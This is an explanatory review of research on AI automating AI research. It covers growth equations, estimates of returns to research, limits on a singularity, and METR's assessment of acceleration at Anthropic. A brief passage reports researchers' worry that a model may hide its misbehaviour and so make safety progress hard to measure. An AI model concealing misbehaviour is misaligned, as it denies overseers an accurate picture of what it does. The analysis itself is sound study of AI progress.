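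Cunningham and colleagues estimate that capability rises by about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index each time effective compute multiplies by e (about 2.72), so one doubling adds about 4.5 points. This whole spurt could add at most that much, which is a little over a quarter of the 16-point gap they report between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

A stall may be temporary. If the AI researchers learned to improve pretraining after practice had become 16 times cheaper, doubling pretraining efficiency would cut the total cost from $53.1 million to $28.1 million, an 89 per cent gain in overall efficiency. Progress could come in several such bursts, and someone watching only the recent trend might mistake one for runaway growth, or conclude during a pause that progress had reached a permanent limit.

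A process can also reach a limit beyond which it can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's basic calculations. If kernels already run at half of a chip's maximum speed, neither human nor AI researchers can make them more than twice as fast on that chip.

### How uneven AI's research skills are

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) break AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. When they wrote, benchmarks mostly covered software engineering, and there was little data on whether AI could help monitor a large training run, a job that depends on rules of thumb and quick interventions.

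OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supplied some evidence in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company's agents succeeded without human help in October on an estimated 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users.

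If a project needed one monitoring task and one serving-code task, and success on one didn't affect the other, agents would finish it unaided about 20 per cent of the time. Perfect monitoring would raise that to 25 per cent, and doubling the success rate on serving code would raise it to about 40 per cent. As with pretraining and practice, most of the remaining gain would come from improving the weaker part.

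The 25 per cent is a little surprising, because Cunningham and colleagues expected AI to give bigger boosts where checking takes little effort, and one of their examples was making inference more efficient. Agents may do well at speeding up a single piece of code against a clear score but struggle to write code that must fit into a large working system. The companies' own test reports are consistent with this. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise them, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but rarely pass tests of complex debugging.

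The success rate of OpenAI's agents also rose quickly, from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the mix of tasks changed over those months. Some of the gain may have come from researchers learning what to hand over. The rates also cover only work that researchers chose to delegate, which probably excludes much of what they expected agents to get wrong.

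METR's 2025 comparison of time horizons across domains found exceptionally fast improvement on mathematics contests and slow improvement in self-driving. A computer can mark a contest answer immediately, whereas a self-driving car has to handle rare events on real roads, and developers collect examples of those much more slowly.

Even results that are relatively easy to check still need someone to check them. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6. The next day, it revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others after a sign error undermined an argument. Chan and colleagues worry that safety research will be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because a model may hide its misbehaviour and make progress hard to measure.

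### Research judgement

Researchers often use the word "taste" for the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying. Taste matters because experiments use scarce computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research compute for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for 100 experiments a month and five of them succeed. An AI that chose experiments well enough for ten to succeed would double the results from the same chips. Writing the experiments' code twice as fast would add nothing if the chips were already busy.

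On some tests, AI judgement is already good. Chan and colleagues describe an early experiment in which AI in some cases outperformed human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. Anthropic compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 beat the humans about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

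People who work with the agents are less impressed. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's staff criticised the agents' research judgement in interviews and complained of "AI slop". *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". METR's staff were also unimpressed by the models' designs for new evaluations.

These findings are compatible, because choosing between two finished proposals is easier than seeing that a question is worth asking. AI may be starting to acquire the harder skill. OpenAI's interviewees credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights about pretraining for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. Interviews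 can't show how valuable those insights were. But if agents acquire good judgement, they could help with the parts of research where a spurt would otherwise stall.

### Do narrow gains spill over?

A single discovery could let progress in narrow skills lead to progress in broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built for narrow optimisation might find an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. An AI running that algorithm could learn messy jobs much as a new employee does, so the shortage of data for those jobs would matter far less.

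80,000 Hours describes a scenario, which it associates with people who expect a fast takeoff, in which AI becomes very good at coding and AI research while remaining a long way from being able to do most jobs. Daily life looks normal while 10 million digital researchers improve algorithms in a data centre. Less than a year later there are 300 million AIs, all smarter than humans, and their owners set them to work on chips, robots and science. In this scenario, narrow AI can lead to broadly capable AI by building it, even if the narrow AI's own skills don't carry over to other fields.

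The opposing case is that success on well-defined optimisation problems may not carry over to other work. Computers have long outperformed people on many such problems, yet a chess program that can beat any human is of no use to a hospital. AI researchers may likewise keep improving benchmark scores without finding the breakthroughs that would let a model learn efficiently in new domains. If nursing or management depends on experience that nobody has recorded, training more efficiently on existing records won't supply it.

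Both sides can accept everything measured so far. They disagree about whether better algorithms can make up for missing experience, which no one has tested decisively. Current evidence weighs slightly against quick spillover. Self-driving lagged well behind mathematics, and WeirdML V2, a benchmark that companies had apparently not trained for, showed no speed-up when the other metrics did. But this evidence comes from a period when people still supplied most of the research ideas, so it is weak evidence about what AI systems with good research judgement might find.

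For now, capabilities differ in how they feed back roughly as follows.

| Capability | Feeds back | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finding more efficient algorithms | Strongly | Gains reach every chip a company owns within months, until they hit a ceiling or a neglected process |
| Writing and debugging research code | Strongly | Researchers can test more ideas, if they have the compute |
| Choosing what to research | Strongly, where AI can do it | Better choices get more out of each experiment |
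| Making training problems with checkable answers | Strongly | The next model learns from them directly |
| Designing chips | Strongly, but late | Computation gets cheaper for every model, once factories have made the chips |
| Monitoring training runs | Weakly | It saves time and failed runs but produces few new ideas |
| Legal, clerical and support work | Weakly | Customers' payments buy compute |
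| Factory and building work by robots | Weakly for now | Robots can't yet build chip plants or more robots; if they could, the effect would be strong |
| Playing chess | Not at all | A stronger player has no means of improving AI and earns little |

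## When does feedback make progress accelerate?

An AI that writes good research code helps build its successor, but it also uses up some of the easier improvements, so the successor faces harder ones. Progress accelerates only if the extra help outweighs the extra difficulty. Most recent work on this balance starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general.

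### Jones's equation with AI as the researcher

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

For AI, A is software efficiency, or how much work AI does with a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets the pace of progress.

The exponent λ accounts for researchers working at the same time who repeat one another's work and get in one another's way, so that doubling their number less than doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The other exponent, β, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The percentage growth rate is δL^λ A^(−β), so if β is 1, the same number of researchers achieves half the percentage growth after each doubling of A.

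With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential if β is above zero, and linear if β is 1. Technology has nonetheless grown exponentially. Jones explained this by exponential growth in the number of people producing ideas.

AI could supply that growing population itself. If AI does all the research, the labour available is computing power C multiplied by efficiency, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

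dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

While computing power stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and the growth equation becomes dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential only if λ exceeds β.

Economists usually write the same condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to software research. The ratio is above 1 exactly when λ is above β. This ratio and the growth exponent (the quantity that Ord calls r) both have their threshold at 1, but they can differ a good deal above it. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, give the link between them: p − 1 = β(r − 1). They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 as an illustration, for which the ratio and the exponent both come to about 1.39, so it would be easy to miss that they are different things. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the ratio is still 1.4 but the exponent is only 1.2. If efficiency starts out growing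 at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months, the first pair of values leads to a singularity after about 17 months and the second after about 32. (A λ of 1.40 is odd in itself. It would mean that doubling the researchers speeds up progress 2.6-fold, which is the opposite of duplication.)

### Fizzles and explosions

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AI researchers. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

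| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed triple | Papers needed double | Papers needed rise by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 papers, 6.8 months | 16 papers, 2 months | 6.8 papers, 0.8 months |

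Research gets harder in all three cases. If each doubling of software efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, progress fizzles. If it takes twice as many, progress is exponential. If it takes only one and a half times as many, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Eth and Davidson use r for the number of times software efficiency doubles with each doubling of cumulative research. It is about 0.6 in the first case, 1 in the second and 1.7 in the third.

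Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. Suppose efficiency takes a month to double when AI first takes over all the research. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Including the first month, efficiency grows 32-fold in about 300 days in the first case and 73 in the second. Eth and Davidson think even the slower case might roughly match the current yearly improvement of leading systems from software, chips and spending combined.

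The number of AI researchers would determine the initial pace. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading company's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as current systems do. Replacing a few thousand people with millions of AI researchers would raise k in the growth equation but leave p unchanged. Progress could therefore jump to a much higher speed when research is automated, then slow down from there.

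### Estimates of the returns to research

We can estimate r before full automation, because ideas also get harder to find for human researchers. If efficiency and research effort have both been growing at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson's roughest example covers computer algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while programming jobs and computing degrees in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year. That would make r about 4, though Eth and Davidson put little trust in the figure.

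Better estimates come from Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in each field as its measure of effort.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Solving Boolean satisfiability problems (a type of logic puzzle) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of these to leading AI. They think the true r might be higher, because the efficiency figures leave out improvements made after a model's main training and much of the gain in what models can do. Correcting for either omission might double r, and their best guess is between 1 and 4. But computing power also grew over the period, and researchers with a fixed supply might have found fewer improvements. With computing power fixed, Eth and Davidson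 lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, with the threshold in the middle.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made new estimates of r for three fields of AI for Epoch AI in 2025. Their central values ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

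Ho and Whitfill themselves argue that the data behind such estimates are weak. When they measured research effort by counting papers on language processing, they got an r of 1.9. But language models also depend on ideas from other fields. Residual connections, for example, which help to train networks with many layers, came largely from computer vision. When they instead measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power, r came out just below 1, because by their figures the efficiency of language models grew at about 1.1 a year in logarithmic terms and OpenAI's combined inputs at about 1.15. That measure leaves out the academic research that OpenAI draws on, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so including it would raise r. Their measure of progress was also only an average, which could hide a recent speed-up from reasoning models.

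Ho and Whitfill also doubt the model. Jones used it to describe whole economies, in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year. In an intelligence explosion, research effort might multiply a thousandfold in a few years, and nobody has observed how research responds to that. The equation also puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments would still take time to run. Ho and Whitfill would prefer experiments to more estimates of this kind. For example, they suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and counting the improvements they find.

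These objections don't show that r is below 1. The errors could run in either direction, and most central estimates are slightly above 1. But these estimates are a weak basis for predicting either a fizzle or an explosion, because changing r from 0.9 to 1.1 reverses the forecast and no available measurement is that precise.

### What one better model would have to do

Cunningham and colleagues devised a test for self-sustaining acceleration that works while people still do part of the research. They follow an improvement through a loop in which research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms raise capability, and greater capability adds to research effort. Acceleration sustains itself if the improvement is larger after one pass through the loop than it was at the start.

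They have rough figures for two of the three steps. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, and so, approximately, has research effort, so they assume that 1 per cent more effort eventually yields 1 per cent more efficiency. For the step from efficiency to capability, they use the 6.5 ECI points gained each time efficiency multiplies by 2.72. The remaining step is x, the proportional rise in research effort from one extra ECI point. The condition is

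1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15

One ECI point must therefore make research about 15 per cent more productive. An extra 1 per cent of research effort then raises efficiency by 1 per cent and capability by 0.065 points. That capability gain makes research about 1 per cent more productive (0.065 × 15 per cent), which matches the original increase in effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

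There is hardly any direct evidence on x. Cunningham and colleagues estimated it roughly from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When the older model came out, in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9 per cent a point. At that rate, an extra 1 per cent of research effort leads to a further gain of about 0.6 per cent, then 0.35, then 0.2. The total, including the original 1 per cent, is about 2.4 per cent, so the feedback more than doubles the original gain but dies out. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

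The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from employees' own impressions, and speeding up people's tasks raises research output by a smaller factor, because research also needs computing power. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the effect was probably rising. If the first eight points had added 5 per cent each, the last eight would have added 13 per cent each, which is close to the threshold. Chan and colleagues likewise judge that the gains have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it.

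The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which efficiency across all of model development improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the first number in the condition would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, so the same 9 per cent would be enough. The calibration therefore gives some reason to think that acceleration was not yet sustaining itself, but a better measurement of one input could reverse that conclusion.

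Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently arrived at a similar condition. He divides the research help that each gain brings by the rate at which further gains get harder. This ratio resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, in that improvements grow from one development cycle to the next when it is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. In his basic model, more money, chips or human researchers speed up progress without changing the ratio, so a company can progress very fast while below 1. A company can also cross 1 without anyone noticing, because the amplification is slow just above it. If companies learn from one another, the industry as a whole can be above 1 even when no single company is.

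### Acceleration without a singularity

Jones's equation with AI as the researcher has a singularity whenever p is above 1, but Ord shows that this comes from assuming a fixed power of A. His main counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate here is log A, which rises by the same amount with each doubling of A. Successive doublings therefore take times roughly in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. Growth is faster than exponential because these times keep getting shorter, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many doublings have happened. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite.

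AI progress might follow Ord's equation if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the others made discoveries. He admits that this would happen only under narrow conditions, since a little duplicated work or a growing shortage of ideas would prevent it. But a rising growth rate is not enough by itself to produce a singularity. If AI capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but still be finite on every date.

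Authors use "intelligence explosion" for both kinds of growth. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for capability reaching infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress compressed into months or less. Ord's argument counts against only the first kind of explosion.

### The time around the loop

In all of these equations, a gain helps research immediately. In practice, someone has to design the next system, train it and put it to work. Ord calls this delay the "generation time" and finds that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

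If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity at t = 1. If the gain of A² instead arrives all at once at the end of each round, and each round takes one unit of time, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 3 million in the fifth round. Growth is still very fast, but A is finite at any given time, because only a finite number of rounds have happened and each adds a finite amount.

A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds must shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to be finite. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, the total is infinite and there can be no singularity, however large the gains. But if it takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total is finite, and there is a singularity even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A. The rounds in Solomonoff's model shrink easily fast enough, since each takes half as long as the last.

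Li and colleagues confirm that in Jones's equation, any fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research removes the singularity, however short the delay. Growth can still be very fast. In the long run, the total number of doublings is multiplied by r in each delay period. If r is 1.4 and the delay is three months, that total nearly quadruples every year. Burtsev finds a similar speed limit. If gains grow by half with each six-month development cycle, they can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, and hiring more researchers can raise that limit only if they shorten the cycle.

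The most obvious obstacle to shorter cycles is retraining. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a better pretraining algorithm doesn't speed up research until a model trained with it is ready. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion but not prevent it. AI researchers could work on improvements that need no long training run, such as better tools around an existing model or short periods of extra training. They could also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could make the next run a third as long and still use ten times as much effective compute. It would have good reason to shorten the run, because a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was ready.

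If the first training run takes three months and each later run takes two-thirds as long as the one before, infinitely many runs would fit into nine months. But if no run can take less than two weeks, each run after about the fifth takes the same time. Ord expects some floor of this kind. Some rounds of improvement take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting its own harness, but they change only a small part of what makes a model good at research and would soon run out of improvements to make. Eth and Davidson agree that training can't keep getting faster forever, and they expect physical limits to end any explosion. The disagreement is over how much shorter training runs could get before then. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on this question.

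If Ord is right about the floor, progress in an explosion would start out exponential, at the pace of human research. It would become faster than exponential while AI shortens the rounds, then settle into a much steeper exponential once they can't get any shorter, and level off as improvements run out. Such an explosion might still be unsafe. If every generation doubled efficiency and took two weeks, there would be 26 doublings in a year. Ord also points out that AI could make research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, which would still bring a decade of progress every year.

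The phases also limit what we can learn from measurements. Whether growth has a singularity depends on the whole future course of the feedback, so Ord argues that a measured r above or below 1 is only limited evidence about what comes later. Even telling acceleration from steady exponential growth takes time. Li and colleagues give a formula for how many improvements an observer would need to see. With their illustrative values, improvements of 10 per cent each and a 5 per cent chance of error either way, the observer would need about 29. By then AI would be 16 times as efficient as at the start, and about 11 of the model's 17 months before the singularity would have passed. The formula assumes that the observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows the starting rate exactly, whereas real observers see occasional model releases.

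### More researchers or better ones

Setting L = CA treats AI progress as an increase in the number of researchers. Ord objects that this describes an "efficiency explosion", and that we still lack a model of growing intelligence. He thinks the efficiency model may be a useful lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter whenever that was more productive. But the model could also be too optimistic, because it assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does.

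Tadepalli's model splits research into many tasks, all of which must be done. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on them per unit of computing power. He finds that, with computing power and human staff fixed, acceleration sustains itself only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, and that extra improvement in one cannot make up for too little in the other.

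If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how poorly tasks substitute for one another, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90 per cent. If only capability improves, the same AI workforce is spread over more tasks. If the available computing power provides AI labour equal to three times the human staff, total research can't exceed four times what the humans achieve alone, however many tasks AI learns to do.

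Each condition has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of AI's efficiency at fixed tasks (0.92 a year in logarithmic terms, or about 2.5-fold) by the growth rate of research staff (0.86), which gives 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, and estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before. He attributes 46 per cent of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to computing power. Because he holds computing power fixed, he counts only the software share, which gives 3.45.

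The uncertainty is large for both. Tadepalli drew the inputs 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published evidence.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so acceleration sustains itself | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

He warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an intelligence explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because it had the lower returns in 80 per cent of the draws.

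That finding depends on how well METR's tasks represent AI research. METR's time horizons are far shorter for some other kinds of work. If much of AI research resembles that work, the share of tasks that AI can do may be growing more slowly than Tadepalli assumes, and capability could be the bottleneck after all. His model also counts better work on a task that AI can already do as a gain in efficiency, so it still assumes that more work can substitute for better work within each task. That assumption is more plausible for fixing a bug than for choosing a research direction.

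Tadepalli's result depends most on how fast efficiency grows. Acceleration sustained itself in none of the draws where efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth, and in 85 per cent of those where it was in the fastest fifth. A figure of this kind could also lower Cunningham and colleagues' threshold from 15 per cent to 7. Outside researchers have had to rely on uncertain estimates of the computing power used to train leading models since 2024, and the companies that could supply better estimates have mostly kept them private.

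## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders can check only part of it. METR examined some of Anthropic's private figures, with the company's permission, to find out whether its models were improving faster than before and whether AI was the reason.

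### Inside Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025.

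| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Main analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The interval in the first row understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. Under other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. So benchmark scores alone aren't enough to tell a slight acceleration from a near-tripling.

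Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger than it is. METR suggested that the figure may be lower with all developers included because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz points out that adding the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that these models don't fit the explanation that scores jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise rose at the old rate. The public models alone could be explained that way.

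METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

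Readers can't check the 80 per cent, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. The company could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said that publishing this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR's judgement that the true figure is near 2 therefore rests partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

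Commercial interests were also involved. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that one indicator in the private version of that document implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

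### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling research labour. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra's calculation splits the growth of effective compute between training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which is three times their normal rate. If compute normally contributes only half as much as algorithms do, the same doubling requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. She settles on 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

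Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

research output = labour^½ × experiment compute^½

If compute for experiments grows no faster than before, doubling research output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives her range of 4 to 9. But faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping the same pace takes more and more labour. After several months of this, she thinks the multiple needed might be about 10.

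The tenfold figure means that each researcher does ten days of work in one day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would duplicate some of each other's work.

The result depends heavily on which of METR's figures is used. The table is based on the assumptions that AI's share is 80 per cent and that compute and algorithms normally contribute equally to growth.

| METR's speed-up | Part due to AI | Algorithmic progress | Labour needed at first |
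|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.2 times as fast | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.6 times as fast | 2.7 times |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.4 times as fast | 6 times |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 4.0 times as fast | 16 times |

The equal weighting of labour and compute matters about as much. In the third row, the labour needed rises from 6 times to about 15 times if labour has a weight of one-third, and falls to about 4 times if it has a weight of two-thirds. Compute for experiments might also have grown faster than before, in which case AI needn't have sped up the researchers by as much. METR's published finding rules out faster growth only for training compute.

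Rough figures from Cunningham and colleagues can test Cotra's allowance for ideas getting harder to find. They assume that efficiency tripled every year at the old pace and that it rises in proportion to research effort. On those figures, the sixfold requirement in the third row would grow to tenfold after two months at the faster pace, 29-fold after six months and about 140-fold after a year. Nobody at Anthropic reports anything close to 140. Either AI has supplied most of the speed-up only recently, which would fit METR's view of late 2025, or ideas get harder to find more slowly than this, or AI's real contribution is smaller. Cotra's 10 is reasonable if most of AI's contribution is recent, but her argument can't establish that it is.

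### What people report about their own work

Measuring researchers' speed directly would be better than inferring it from the models' performance. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* makes a similar point. AI's success rate on a benchmark that involves rerunning the code and data behind a published paper rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. But that result can't show how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, because measuring that requires evidence from inside the company.

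The inside evidence for a tenfold uplift is informal. In Slack polls, staff voting with emoji said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. Cotra notes that this closely matches her own figure of 10. METR considered the polls very loose evidence.

People also report larger gains in speed than in the value of what they produce. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. If the Slack figure overstated value to the same extent, 12 times the speed would mean roughly 6 to 8 times the value. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 by March 2027. That would be continued growth, but not fast enough to become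 explosive within a year.

Output figures are harder for staff to exaggerate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree, and even his estimate is far below a tenfold increase.

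A controlled trial would normally show how much AI speeds up developers, but few developers will now take part in one. METR's first trial, with data from early 2025, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20 per cent. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to join because they would have to do some of their tasks without AI. The developers who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate the benefit. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made their time on each task hard to measure.

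### Extrapolating to superintelligence

Cotra's most alarming claim is conditional. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

How much progress that year would bring depends on how the pace changes from here. The table starts from twice the old pace.

| Pace over the next 12 months | Progress, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Stays at twice the old rate | 2 |
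| Doubles every six months | 4.3 |
| Doubles every three months | 10.8 |

Her extrapolation will come true only if the pace keeps doubling every few months or superintelligence is only a few ordinary years of progress away. METR's published figures don't establish either condition. The 1.9 figure compares one rate before October 2025 with one rate after it, so it doesn't show whether the second rate is still rising.

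METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But Anthropic redacted the details, and the absence of a bottleneck doesn't make the feedback strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Under Cotra's equal weighting, a tenfold gain in labour raises research effort only about threefold. Cunningham and colleagues' rough threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is 15 per cent more research productivity for each ECI point, which would have required about a tenfold gain between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 alone.

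Others who extrapolate from Anthropic's data get later dates. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year. Those dates are also very soon, and they are for automating research, which would come before superintelligence.

### Do the scores measure research ability?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that the benchmark scores behind METR's estimate reflect ability in research as a whole. Companies train their models on the kind of checkable tasks that benchmarks favour, so scores can rise without the models getting better at the rest of research. Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which agents received the research questions behind unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference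 NeurIPS, and human researchers graded the agents' work. The agents could build the experimental set-up, but they failed badly at the rest and persisted with approaches that were obviously not working.

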